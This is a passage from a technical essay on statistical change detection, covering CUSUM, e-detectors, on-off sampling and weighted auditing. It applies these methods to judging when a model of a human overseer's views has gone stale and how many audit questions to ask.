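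1,000 ≤ average total at the alarm ≤ average number of audits until the alarm

The average run length is therefore at least 1,000.

The proof requires only that the bets be fair or unfavourable while the model is current, so the gamblers can learn or mix their bets as before, without knowing anything about the disagreement rate after the change. The guarantee on the average run length holds however good the bets are, but poor bets make detection slower.

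Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They treated an average margin of −1 or worse as normal and looked for a rise above +1, assuming only that no margin exceeds 80 points. They set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

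The simple threshold can be much stricter than necessary for CUSUM. Setting the CUSUM alarm at a likelihood ratio of 20 guarantees an average run length of at least 20, but the actual figure in the running example is about 375. Setting the threshold more precisely requires a good model of the answers before the change. When no such model is available, Shin and colleagues recommend the sum over CUSUM, because at the same threshold the sum never raises the alarm later.

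How much restarting helps depends on how the gambler bets. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) trained models on white wines to predict quality, then fed them 1,000 more white wines followed by red ones. Their gambler always kept part of the stake out of play, which limited the losses. With one of the models, a random forest, the one-off test took a median of 70 red wines to raise an alarm, CUSUM took 68 and Shiryaev-Roberts took 64. The thresholds were 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 respectively, so the comparison does not equalize their false alarm rates. Still, a one-off test whose gambler holds back part of the stake can remain useful for some time.

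Vovk and colleagues' versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts measure how much a single gambler's wealth has grown since each earlier date. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) instead restarts the betting at each possible date of the change, combines the results, and finds a significantly shorter detection delay.

### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

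Operators who rely on a guarantee on average run length accept that false alarms will happen eventually. They may prefer to limit the chance of ever having one. Shin and colleagues show that this is possible if the gamblers' starting stakes add up to no more than one unit. The combined wealth is then an ordinary e-process, and if the alarm is raised when it reaches 20, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%.

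Later gamblers must then start with very little. If the nth gambler starts with 1/(n × (n + 1)), the stakes add up to one, but the gambler who arrives just after audit 500 has about four millionths of a unit. At a disagreement rate of 25%, that gambler needs about 167 audits to reach 20. If the change comes after 5,000 audits, the gambler who arrives then needs about 217. This is far faster than the one-off test, which would need nearly 4,000, but the delay still grows with the logarithm of the number of audits before the change.

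Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, prove that an e-detector with threshold A has at most an m/A chance of raising a false alarm in the first m audits. Operators who run 200 audits a year and want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first year can set A to 4,000. The expected detection delay is then about 90 audits, whenever the change comes. For a system that can ask its overseer more questions after an alarm, this seems better than a false-alarm guarantee that lasts forever.

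Saha and Ramdas's detector also works without a known baseline. For each possible baseline rate, such as 8%, 10% or 12%, it adds up the evidence against that rate from every starting date. It raises an alarm only when the evidence against every candidate rate is strong. It catches falls as well as rises, but it needs a stretch of answers from before the change. If the overseer's views change before the first audit, the answers look the same as those of an overseer who has always disagreed 25% of the time.

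### Ignoring harmless shifts

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas, presents a monitor that uses a tolerance margin like the one described earlier to ignore harmless shifts. The monitor also allows for uncertainty in the baseline. For an overseer model, it would work like this.

1. From the acceptance check, calculate an upper confidence limit for the baseline.
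2. Add the tolerance.
3. After each audit, calculate a lower confidence limit for the present disagreement rate.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the baseline limit plus the tolerance.

The lower limits form a confidence sequence, which means that with, say, 97.5% probability, all of them lie below the true rate, however long monitoring continues. The guarantee for an ordinary confidence limit covers only a single check. If the baseline limit also holds with 97.5% probability, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

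This protection slows detection when the baseline is uncertain. With the earlier acceptance check of 200 audits, the upper limit is about 15%, and a tolerance of five points raises the threshold to 20%. At a true rate of 25%, each audit yields only about 0.007 of log evidence, so an alarm takes around 500 audits even if the change comes at the start.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the monitor on image classifiers. One network learned to read clean handwritten digits and then received distorted ones in batches of 50. Only shifting the digits' position consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of ten percentage points, although a person would arguably find it the mildest of the distortions. In another experiment, a classifier gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the monitor tracked how often the set missed the right one. Of three levels of artificial fog,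 only the heaviest consistently pushed the miss rate past a five-point tolerance. The visible change in the inputs is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is still reliable.

The monitor also works when the error rate keeps changing, but it then tests the average error rate since launch, which responds slowly to a late change. If the error rate jumps to 25% after 500 audits at 10%, the average takes another 250 audits to reach 15%. The lower confidence limit takes even longer to pass 15%, so this version is better for judging the system's whole record than for checking whether the overseer agrees with it today.

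Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that operators can turn the monitor into a changepoint detector by starting a new test at every observation and acting on the first to raise an alarm. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the present error rate instead of the average since launch. Its gambler bets nothing while past errors average below the permitted level, which avoids losing money in quiet periods. But if that average covers the whole history, the gambler is slow to start betting after a late change. With a permitted level of 15% and a change after 500 quiet audits, the gambler again takes about 250 more audits to start betting in earnest. Averaging only the last 50 answers cuts this delay to about 17.

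Timans and colleagues find that such a window lets a monitor detect a change sooner but can cause more false alarms. If the window is used only to choose the bet, every round remains fair and the guarantee still holds. If the monitor also discards old losses, it has in effect restarted and needs a threshold designed for restarts.

### Gradual drift

An overseer's views often change slowly, so a model of them can get worse for a long time before a CUSUM raises an alarm. Suppose the rate of disagreement between the model and the overseer climbs steadily from 10% to 25% over 200 audits. A CUSUM score designed to detect a 25% rate tends to rise only once the rate passes 16.6%, which happens after about 88 audits. Rising at its average rate from there, the score would reach the alarm level of 4 at about audit 186, though random variation will often trigger the alarm earlier.

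Splitting the stake between bets on small and large changes helps, because the bets on a small rise start to gain sooner. A fixed baseline is also essential, because if the operators keep updating it from recent answers, a slow drift raises the baseline along with the disagreement rate, and the two may never differ enough to cause an alarm.

Experiments suggest that sequential tests can catch drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas changed the mix of two classes slightly every 200 observations, and their monitor consistently detected the harmful shift. Timans and colleagues mixed a growing share of unfamiliar images into a stream. A plain running average followed the true error rate closely but raised many false alarms, while the betting tests stayed within their false-alarm limit but took longer to detect the change.

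### Several answers from one sitting

An overseer's mood may affect all the answers they give in one sitting. Suppose the overseer disagrees with the model on 5% of cases in nine sittings out of ten, and on 55% in the other one, when they are tired or annoyed. The overall rate is still 10%. But if each sitting has ten audits, a bad sitting adds about 4.2 to the CUSUM score on average, and at least half of bad sittings would set off an alarm at level 4. False alarms would come about every 200 audits instead of every 1,000.

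E-detectors do not solve this problem because, like the betting test, they require the chance of disagreement on the next audit to be at most 10% whatever the earlier answers were. After an irritable overseer has disagreed three times in a row, that chance is well above 10%.

The simplest solution is to do only one audit per sitting. If that is impractical, the gambler can bet once per sitting on the share of answers that disagree. The game is fair as long as the average share is 10% regardless of what happened in earlier sittings. If the answers within a sitting are in fact independent, this method loses about a third of the information in a sitting of ten. That loss is reasonable when the alternative is a false alarm after every bad day.

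A third option is to model the dependence. Xie and colleagues describe a form of CUSUM that uses the probability of each answer given the earlier ones, and Saha and Ramdas develop a detector for sequences of dependent yes-or-no results. Both could make better use of the answers, but the first needs a sound model of how one answer affects the next, and the second assumes that each result depends only on the one before it.

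### After the alarm

An alarm is a reason to stop acting on the model's predictions and go back to asking the overseer. A false alarm leads to some unnecessary questions, but waiting for certainty means continuing to act on a stale model's predictions.

The alarm does not show when the change happened, but CUSUM gives a rough estimate, the last audit at which S was zero, which is audit 502 in the table above. In *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, Saha and Ramdas (2025) developed a more careful method that works with any detection rule. It tests each possible date and keeps those that the answers do not rule out. They prove that if false alarms are bound to happen eventually, no such set of dates can be guaranteed to contain the true one, because the alarm may come before the change. The guarantee therefore covers only cases in which the alarm follows a real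 change.

Operators can use these dates to identify which stored answers predate the change and may mislead a retrained model, and which recent decisions the overseer should review.

The operators then retrain or repair the model and measure a new baseline, which should use fresh answers that played no part in the alarm or the retraining. The answers that set off the alarm tend to overstate the disagreement rate, because the alarm goes off when disagreements cluster. In the table, six of the twelve answers from audit 503 onwards are disagreements, a rate of 50%, although a true rate of 25% could easily have produced them.

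If the fresh answers suggest the alarm was false, the operators can keep the old model and baseline, reset S to zero and continue. They should not keep a stale model and adopt 25% as its new baseline. The alarms would stop, but the model would still be wrong about a quarter of the overseer's answers.

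## How many fresh answers are needed, and how often should they be sought?

How long a stale model stays in use depends on how many audits the test needs and how quickly the overseer supplies them. The number needed depends mostly on the size of the change. Operators choose how often to request audits, and more frequent requests take more of the overseer's time.

### Audits needed to detect a rise

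Lorden's lower bound on the delay doubles as a planning rule:

audits to detect a change ≈ log(average run length) / information per audit

This is a first-order law, meaning its percentage error shrinks towards zero as false alarms become very rare. Xie and colleagues report that it also holds for Pollak's measure of delay. The law extends to dependent answers if we replace the information per audit with the long-run average growth of the log likelihood ratio.

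The table applies the law to a 10% baseline and one false alarm per 1,000 audits. The last column gives the approximate delay of a CUSUM tuned to each rise.

| Rate after the change | Information per audit | Audits by the first-order law | Audits with the best CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.092 | 75 | 37 |
| 20% | 0.044 | 156 | 62 |
| 15% | 0.012 | 565 | 140 |
| 12% | 0.0021 | 3,300 | 350 |

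The law overstates the delay most for small rises. For a rise to 12%, it predicts a delay of 3,300 audits, long enough for about three false alarms, while the CUSUM figure is 350. But the same CUSUM raises an alarm about every 1,000 audits when nothing has changed, so an alarm from it is weak evidence of a change. If the operators make false alarms a thousand times rarer, the delay for a rise to 12% grows to about 3,100 audits.

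The law's figures are safer for planning because they are fairly close to the delays at 6.9, the higher alarm level that operators need for a proven guarantee.

For small rises, the information per audit is roughly

rise² / (2 × baseline × (1 − baseline))

so halving the rise roughly quadruples the number of audits. After n audits, a rise of δ has added about nδ disagreements. Chance alone moves the count by about 0.3√n, since a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.3 at a 10% baseline. The extra disagreements stand out only when nδ is several times 0.3√n, and the n at which this happens is proportional to 1/δ².

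The formula also implies that monitoring a more accurate model takes fewer audits. By the first-order law, detecting a rise of five percentage points would take about 200 audits for the best-predicted fifth of Wu and colleagues' participants, whose baseline was 2.4%, and about 1,200 for the worst-predicted fifth, whose baseline was 30.3%.

### The extra cost of an uncertain baseline

An uncertain baseline also makes the false-alarm rate uncertain. Suppose the operators take a baseline of 10% from the earlier acceptance check of 200 audits and set a CUSUM's alarm level at 4, expecting a false alarm every 1,000 audits. If the true baseline is 12%, false alarms will come about every 420 audits, and if it is 15%, about every 170. If it is 8%, they will come about every 3,200, but the operators have no way of knowing that the baseline is that low.

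Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, found the same problem in a CUSUM for normally distributed measurements. Even when they estimated the baseline from 1,000 past observations, estimation error substantially affected the average run length. They use simulation to adjust the alarm level. For an overseer model, the procedure would be as follows.

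1. Treat the measured baseline of 10% as the truth.
2. Simulate many acceptance checks of 200 audits at that rate, each of which gives its own slightly wrong estimate of the baseline.
3. For each estimate, set up the CUSUM as the operators would, and work out how far its alarm level falls short of the one that gives the intended run length.
4. Raise the real alarm level by enough to cover 90% of these shortfalls.

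The average run length then meets the target in roughly 90% of applications. Gandy and Kvaløy found that this slows detection only modestly. A rough version of the same idea in the running example protects against any baseline up to 12.7%, the 90% upper confidence limit from 200 audits. This raises the alarm level from 4 to about 5.7 and the detection delay from 37 audits to about 55.

They advise against choosing an alarm level that makes the run length correct on average across possible estimates. A few lucky estimates produce very long runs that dominate the average, so this correction lowers the alarm level and makes early false alarms more common.

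A larger acceptance check reduces the problem by measuring the baseline more precisely. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026), a study of factory monitoring, recommends at least 100 groups of baseline measurements when the false-alarm guarantee has to be firm. Measuring a baseline disagreement rate of 10% to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 860 audits, and measuring it to within one point takes about 3,500. Operators who want to detect a rise to 15% may therefore need more answers to measure the baseline than to detect the rise. Some of the baseline answers can be recent ones that the developers held back from training.

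### From audits to decisions

An audit rate of 2% means one audit per 50 decisions, so 75 audits take 3,750 decisions. If the disagreement rate has risen by 15 percentage points, the stale model makes about 560 extra errors in that time. In general,

extra errors before detection = rise × audits needed / audit rate

| Rate after the change | Audits needed | Decisions at a 2% audit rate | Extra errors |
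|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 3,750 | 560 |
| 20% | 156 | 7,800 | 780 |
| 15% | 565 | 28,000 | 1,400 |
| 12% | 3,300 | 165,000 | 3,300 |

Smaller increases in the model's error rate cause more extra errors in total before the alarm. Halving the increase halves the extra errors per decision but makes detection take about four times as long, so the total roughly doubles. Whether an increase of two points is harmless therefore depends on how many extra errors it causes over 165,000 decisions.

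Doubling the audit rate halves the number of decisions before detection. It also doubles the rate of false alarms per decision, but the operators can correct this by raising the alarm level slightly, which adds about eight audits to each detection.

### A best audit rate

A simple calculation illustrates how to balance the overseer's time against the harm from a stale model. Let r be the audit rate and c the value of the overseer's time spent on one audit. Let λ, which stood for a bet earlier, now be the chance that the overseer's views change at any given decision. Let d be the number of audits needed to detect the change, and L the added loss per decision while the model is stale.

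Audits cost cr per decision. Each change goes undetected for d/r decisions and costs L on each of them, which comes to λdL/r per decision on average. The total is

cost per decision = cr + λdL/r

Raising r increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

r = √(λdL/c)

Suppose views change once every 20,000 decisions on average and detection takes 75 audits. A stale model makes 0.15 extra errors per decision, so L/c is 1.5 if a wrong decision is as bad as ten audits. The best audit rate is then √(75 × 1.5 / 20,000), or 7.5% of decisions. An assistant that makes 200 decisions a day would ask 15 audit questions a day and detect a change after about five days.

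The audit rate doesn't need to be exact, because auditing at twice or half the best rate raises the total cost by only 25%. Auditing at a rate of 2% would double the minimum cost.

Few operators can estimate λ well, but the square root also limits the effect of a poor guess. If views change four times as often as operators assume, the best rate only doubles.

The formula ignores false alarms, which is a serious omission here. With one false alarm per 1,000 audits and an audit rate of 7.5%, false alarms come about every 13,000 decisions, more often than real changes. Cutting the false alarm rate to one per 10,000 audits raises d to about 100 and the best audit rate to 8.7%. False alarms then come about every 115,000 decisions, which seems well worth the extra audits.

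The formula also assumes that changes are far enough apart for the test to detect one before the next occurs. For a rise to 15%, with the same cost per error, the best rate of seeking fresh answers is about 12%. For a rise to 12%, it is about 18%, but detection would then take 18,000 decisions, nearly the whole average interval between changes. When detection takes that long, retraining on fresh answers at regular intervals makes more sense than waiting for an alarm.

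Frequent audits take more of the overseer's time and can also make each answer less informative. The Claude Code testers, for example, became less careful as prompts accumulated.

### When questions dwindle

The best rate in this formula falls as the system gets older only if the overseer's views become less likely to change. This conflicts with the design of agents that ask less and less, such as Cohen and Hutter's.

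Suppose an agent asks with probability 1/√t at decision t. This would be a reasonable schedule for a fixed overseer. By decision one million the agent has asked about 2,000 questions, which is only 0.2% of its decisions. But if the overseer's views then change, the number of questions in the next D decisions is about

2 × (√(1,000,000 + D) − √1,000,000)

and this reaches 75 only when D is about 76,000. With disagreement at 25%, the agent makes about 11,500 extra errors in that time. A change at decision 10,000 would have taken only about 8,900 decisions to detect.

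An agent that asks at decision t with probability 1/t would do far worse. It asks only about 2.3 questions each time its number of decisions grows tenfold, so in practice it would never collect 75 more answers after decision one million.

A minimum audit rate prevents the delay from growing. At a constant 2%, detecting a change takes 3,750 decisions, whether the change comes early or late. This rate requires 20,000 questions, instead of 2,000, over the first million decisions.

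The 1/√t schedule is justified if the chance of a change falls in proportion to 1/t, because the formula for the best audit rate then gives a rate proportional to 1/√t. The schedule might suit an overseer whose preferences gradually settle, but a designer would need evidence of that before asking questions less often.

### Asking more when the evidence rises

A constant audit rate means asking as many questions when the model looks current as when it looks stale. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, instead use the evidence so far to decide whether to take the next observation.

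Their method adds a second, lower threshold to Shiryaev's rule, which tracks the probability p that a change has already happened. The system raises an alarm when p passes the upper threshold and skips observations while p is below the lower one. During a skip, p still rises slowly because a change could happen at any time, and observations resume when p reaches the lower threshold.

Suppose the prior is one change per 20,000 decisions and the lower threshold is 1%. When p is 1%, an agreement lowers it to about 0.83%, and the system then requests no fresh answers for about 33 decisions. A disagreement raises p to about 2.5%, and the system keeps requesting answers until about six agreements have brought p back down. While nothing changes, the system audits about 7% of decisions.

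Banerjee and Veeravalli simulated normally distributed measurements whose average shifts by one standard deviation. Their rule used 25% fewer observations before the change than Shiryaev's, with about the same delay. Allowing 10% more delay let them cut observations by up to 70%. Their rule also clearly beat skipping at random in a comparison that used half the observations. Its advantage shrank when the prior made changes frequent, because past observations are then less informative about the present.

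They later developed a version without a prior, called DE-CuSum ("data-efficient CuSum"). *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) defines it as follows.

1. While the score S is zero or above, take every observation and add its log likelihood ratio, as in CUSUM.
2. If S falls below zero, stop observing and add a small fixed amount μ at each step.
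3. When S climbs back to zero, start observing again.
4. Raise an alarm when S passes the alarm level.

Before a change, the system takes roughly a fraction μ / (μ + k) of the possible observations, where k is the average fall in the score S per observation. In the running example k is 0.072, so a μ of about 0.0015 gives an audit rate of 2%. An agreement when S is zero lowers it to −0.18, and the system then asks for no answers for about 120 decisions. Pauses can't be much longer than this, because a single agreement never takes S below −0.18.

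With an alarm level of 4, DE-CuSum needs 37 audits to detect a rise to 25%, the same number as CUSUM. About one run of audits in six leads to an alarm and the rest end in a pause, so there are about five pauses on average. Detection takes roughly 700 decisions in total, whereas auditing 2% of decisions at random would take 1,850 with the same frequency of false alarms.

DE-CuSum's advantage over a constant audit rate grows when the operators want fewer false alarms. Raising the alarm level to 6.9 adds about 32 audits. Collecting them takes 1,600 more decisions at a constant 2% rate, but little more than 32 with DE-CuSum, which collects them almost consecutively. Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that DE-CuSum's extra delay compared with observing everything stays below a fixed limit, however high the alarm level. In their simulations, the extra delay was small when they took half the observations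 and about six time steps when they took a quarter. They note that savings are larger when each observation carries more information. Their measurements carried about three times as much information as one of these audits, so an overseer model would probably gain less at the same sampling rates.

These methods have a drawback when the overseer is human. Once evidence that the model is stale starts to rise, the system asks about every decision, so mood and fatigue could distort the answers when accuracy matters most. Operators can limit the system to asking about one decision in five during these periods. If they shorten the pauses between periods to keep the overall rate of questions at 2%, detection takes about 800 decisions, which is still less than half as many as random auditing needs.

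*Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) extends on-off sampling to changes of unknown size by designing for the least favorable one. For disagreement rates, this is the smallest rise worth detecting, since any larger rise pushes the score up faster. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) describes a method that switches between observations that use few resources and better ones that use more, choosing the better ones when the score is at zero or above. Its detection delay stays within a constant of the delay from using the best observations throughout. With an overseer, the first kind might be a quick yes or no and the second a considered answer, but the method assumes that the change would show up in both.

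### How far adaptive auditing can go

Adaptive auditing cannot remove the wait for the first question after a change. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves that this wait adds to the time needed to collect evidence. For any rule that decides when to ask from its own past answers, the worst-case delay in decisions is at least about

log(A) / information per audit + 1 / audit rate

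where A sets how rare false alarms must be. With A at 1,000 and an audit rate of 2%, the sum is 75 + 50, or 125 decisions. DE-CuSum with its alarm level at 6.9 has a worst-case delay of about 800. Cao leaves open whether any rule can reach the bound.

The theorem requires a limit on the probability of false alarms in an initial period, because a system could meet a minimum average run length and still nearly always start with a false alarm. For example, it could toss a biased coin once and, 98% of the time, raise an alarm at the first decision and never audit anything. The other 2% of the time, it would audit everything and use a very high alarm level. Its average audit rate would be 2%, and its average run length could be as long as required.

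Changes in the cases themselves can trigger audits sooner. Cao tested this on models that predicted income and travel time from US survey data. The monitor watched the inputs, which it could observe without requesting labels, and requested every label when the inputs seemed to shift. For harmful input shifts, the monitor was 3.4 to 19.5 times faster than the best of three controllers that used only past labels.

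But an overseer can change their mind without any change in the inputs. When Cao raised the travel-time model's error rate without changing the inputs, under a label budget of 0.2%, the input trigger missed the change within 200,000 decisions in all 500 runs. A controller similar to DE-CuSum missed it in only two runs, with an average delay of about 42,500 decisions. By the first-order law, sampling at a constant 0.2% would have taken about 1.3 million decisions to detect the change.

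The input trigger can also overwhelm the overseer with questions when nothing is wrong. The income model, trained on Californians, made fewer errors on people from Washington, DC, but the monitor still requested more than 99% of the labels because the inputs were different. A system that used such a trigger with a human overseer would need a firm cap on questions and some audits that do not depend on the inputs.

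### A weekly sample of 300

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix audits a language model that judges short explanations of why the service is recommending a show. The judge passes or rejects hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and people check about 300 of them. Here the overseer is a panel of human raters, and the judge is the overseer model.

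Each week's sample contains the same proportions of explanations that the judge passed at once, passed after revision, and rejected for good. The team oversamples new shows because it expects drift to appear there first. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority view counts as correct.

The team scores the judge on how often it rejects bad explanations, how often it passes good ones, and how often it rejects bad ones for the right reason. It scores each rater against the same majority view. The judge is acceptable on a measure if

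judge's score ≥ raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

A lower score on any measure raises an alert and triggers a revision of the judge's instructions, which a person must approve. The team applies the rule to the whole sample and separately to new shows. The judge passed every week of a five-week test with tens of millions of members, so the alert has never led to a revision in live use.

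For comparison, counting disagreements in 300 representative cases could detect moderate changes within a week. If the baseline disagreement rate is 10%, an alarm set at 40 or more disagreements would go off falsely in about 4% of weeks. It would catch a rise to 25% almost every time and a rise to 15% about 81% of the time, but a rise to 12% only about 26% of the time. Accumulating evidence from week to week would help detect the rise to 12%, but by the first-order law detection would still take about 11 weeks.

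The sample is less informative about how often the judge rejects bad explanations, which Kong and colleagues consider the most important measure, because only the bad explanations in the sample count towards it. If 30 of the 300 were bad and the judge's miss rate rose from its usual 10% to 25%, it would miss seven or eight of them on average instead of three. Chance could easily hide that difference in a single week.

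The threshold for accepting the judge also depends on how much the raters' scores differ. If three raters agree with the majority on 93%, 92% and 91% of cases, the judge needs at least 90%. If they score 95%, 93% and 88%, their average is still 92%, but the judge needs only about 85%. Kong and colleagues intend the threshold to fall when cases are hard enough to divide people. But a standard deviation calculated from three raters is very uncertain, so the threshold may shift several points by chance.

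The rule tests whether the judge is about as good as a typical rater, not whether it has become worse. A judge that starts well above the threshold can decline for months without an alert, because each week's result is calculated without the earlier ones. Running a CUSUM on the same weekly answers would test for this decline without extra ratings.

Reviewers who read the answers also found problems that the scores did not reflect. Some answers made poor comparisons between stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural contexts, and some explanations met every criterion but still read oddly. When one of these problems recurs, the team revises the guidelines for both the raters and the judge.

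Three ratings for each of 300 explanations come to at least 900 ratings a week, far more than one person could reasonably give. An overseer who answers 20 audits a week would take nearly four weeks to give 75 answers, about half a year to give 565, and more than three years to give 3,300.

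## Which cases should be put to the real overseer?

When an overseer can answer only 20 audits a week, the choice of cases matters. Answers on the cases where the model is least sure are good for retraining it but are a poor guide to whether it has gone stale, because the overseer often disagrees with the model on those cases even when nothing has changed.

### How selection can imitate a change

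The overseer model described earlier disagrees with its overseer on 5% of routine requests and 45% of financial ones, and one request in eight is financial. Audits drawn evenly from all requests therefore show 10% disagreement. If the system favors doubtful cases, so that half of its audits are financial, they show 25%, the same as for the stale model in the running example. A CUSUM with its alarm level at 4 would then raise an alarm after about 37 audits, even though the overseer, the requests and the model have not changed.

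*Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming (BIG) Data* (2016) describes the same problem in models that learn from a stream of data. Change detectors assume that errors are spread evenly over time unless something has changed, and choosing cases by the model's uncertainty breaks that assumption. Choosing cases this way can also hide a change, because a system that gradually stops asking about a difficult topic will record less disagreement without getting better.

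One remedy is to measure the baseline under the same selection rule. If half of the acceptance audits were financial too, the baseline is 25% and the test checks for a rise above that. This works only while the rule stays fixed. Many selection rules adjust their confidence threshold as cases arrive, and retraining the model changes its confidence scores. Either can shift the baseline. Cases the model is unsure about also give weaker evidence. A rise from 45% to 60% yields 0.045 nats of information per audit, about half as much as a rise from 10% to 25%.

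The other remedy is to select cases at random with known probabilities and correct for the selection by weighting. If the system audits a case with probability π, a disagreement on that case counts as 1/π disagreements. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Here is how it works for 8,000 decisions.

| Requests | Decisions | Audit probability | Audits | Disagreements found | Each counts as | Estimated total |
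|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 7,000 | 1% | 70 | 3.5 | 100 | 350 |
| Financial | 1,000 | 7% | 70 | 31.5 | 14.3 | 450 |

The raw disagreement rate in these 140 audits is 25%, but the weighted estimate is 800 out of 8,000, or 10%. (The disagreements are averages, which is why they include halves.)

The betting test can use the same weights:

new W = old W × (1 + λ × (wD − 0.10))

where w is the share of decisions of that type divided by its share of audits. In this example w is 1.75 for routine requests and 0.25 for financial ones, so a surprising routine disagreement carries seven times the weight of a financial one. The bet is fair if the overall disagreement rate is still 10%, whatever mixture of cases the system audits.

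*Confidence Decision Trees* splits the stream in two, chooses cases to label by uncertainty in one half and at random in the other, and runs the change detector only on the random half. This is simpler because it needs no weights, but the labels from the uncertainty half contribute nothing to the test.

### Auditing in proportion to expected error

Given freedom to choose the probabilities, which ones estimate the disagreement rate most precisely? Let p(x) be the probability that the overseer disagrees with the prediction on case x, and π(x) the probability that the system audits it. Over n decisions, the variance of the weighted estimate is

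(1/n) × (average of p(x)/π(x) − disagreement rate²)

Only the average of p/π depends on how the operators allocate audits. Raising π slightly for one kind of case reduces its p/π by p/π² for each unit of extra auditing. If that gain were larger for some cases than for others, moving audits to them would help. At the best allocation it is therefore equal everywhere, which means that

π(x) is proportional to √p(x)

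Financial requests are nine times as likely as routine ones to produce a disagreement, so the system should audit them three times as often. Auditing them much more often than that would be wasteful.

| How many times as often the system audits a financial request | Audits needed for the same precision |
|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 100 |
| 3 | 78 |
| 9 | 100 |
| 20 | 157 |

As in the third row, auditing cases in direct proportion to their probability of disagreement always gives the same precision as auditing uniformly, because the rare disagreements on cases that are seldom audited carry very large weights.

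Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, apply this reasoning to averages in general, such as a politician's approval rating. Their method predicts the answer for every case, obtains the real answer for some, and uses the weighted errors to correct the average prediction. With f for the prediction, Y for the real answer and ξ equal to 1 if the method asks for it and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the average over all cases of

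f + (Y − f) × ξ/π

Its variance is

(1/n) × (variance of Y + average of (Y − f)² × (1/π − 1))

The best π is proportional to the root mean square of the error. For yes-or-no predictions, this is √p again.

The errors aren't known in advance, so the method has to estimate them. For numerical answers, Zrnic and Candès train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors, ideally on data the first model has not seen. For yes-or-no answers, they use 2 × min(q, 1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of a yes. In their experiments, the method needed over 80% fewer labels than classical methods, though part of that reduction comes from using the model's predictions and would remain if the cases were chosen at random.

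If the predictor is well calibrated, the yes-or-no score is exactly twice the probability of an error, so setting audit rates by the score alone produces the nine-to-one allocation in the table and saves no audits. Mixing the score half and half with a uniform rate gives a ratio of about 3.7 to one, which needs 79 audits, one more than the minimum.

### The dispute over targeting

In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) question whether targeting helps in practice. They reran Zrnic and Candès's code on a post-election survey and found that a purely uniform rate gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than the half-and-half mixture. They found a similar pattern in three other datasets, one of them synthetic.

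They also prove a theorem that seems to settle the matter against targeting. Under its conditions, a learning rule that tunes the probability of asking ends up at a constant rate, the highest the budget permits. The conditions are these:

- Cases arrive independently from a distribution that never changes, and the aim is to estimate the average answer.
- The probability of asking may depend on past cases and answers, but not on the case now under consideration.
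- That probability may not exceed the budgeted share at any step, so questions saved early cannot pay for more questions later.
- The rule has an estimate of the average squared error that is bounded and correct to within constant factors.

The theorem is compatible with the variance formula because of the second condition. If π cannot depend on the current case, it factors out of the average, leaving the average squared error divided by π. Doubtful cases then cannot be favored, and the only way to reduce the variance is to ask more often. Any saving from targeting beyond what comes from using predictions requires letting π differ between cases, which the theorem does not cover.

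The real evidence against targeting therefore comes from the experiments, which cover a narrower range of conditions than the theorem might suggest. Sfyraki and Wang requested labels for 15% to 40% of cases. At such high rates, much of the remaining uncertainty can come from the natural spread of the answers, which no selection rule reduces. The possible gain from targeting is also small unless the chance of disagreement varies a great deal between cases. If half of the cases have a 20% chance of disagreement and half have a 50% chance, perfect targeting saves only about 5% of the audits.

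Bad uncertainty scores can make targeting worse than useless. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show this with predictors trained on little data, and with language models that state too much confidence in their answers. Their remedy is a compromise between the targeted rule and the uniform one:

π proportional to (targeted π)^(1 − ρ) × (uniform π)^ρ

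A ρ of 0 gives full targeting and a ρ of 1 gives uniform sampling. The method estimates the predictor's errors from an initial batch of labels, then picks the ρ with the lowest worst-case variance, assuming those estimates are off by no more than a set limit. For a calibrated yes-or-no predictor, the halfway point of this path is the square-root rule, which is one reason a compromise can beat both ends. On survey, census and text-labeling data, the robust version was essentially never worse than either end. But its guarantee holds only for large samples, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen limit can leave the rule too close to uniform or too far from it. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address the same brittleness by learning a smooth rule that turns uncertainty scores into sampling probabilities.

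In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) choose each new case to label from the whole remaining pool, whereas sequential active inference decides once about each case as it passes. An operator could choose cases from a day's log of decisions in the same way. On most of the datasets they tried, their method needed fewer labels than sequential active inference. But uniform sampling without predictions beat their method at every budget on two datasets, an HIV drug screen and a survey about online scams. Uniform sampling combined with predictions beat it on those two and on a set of malware samples.

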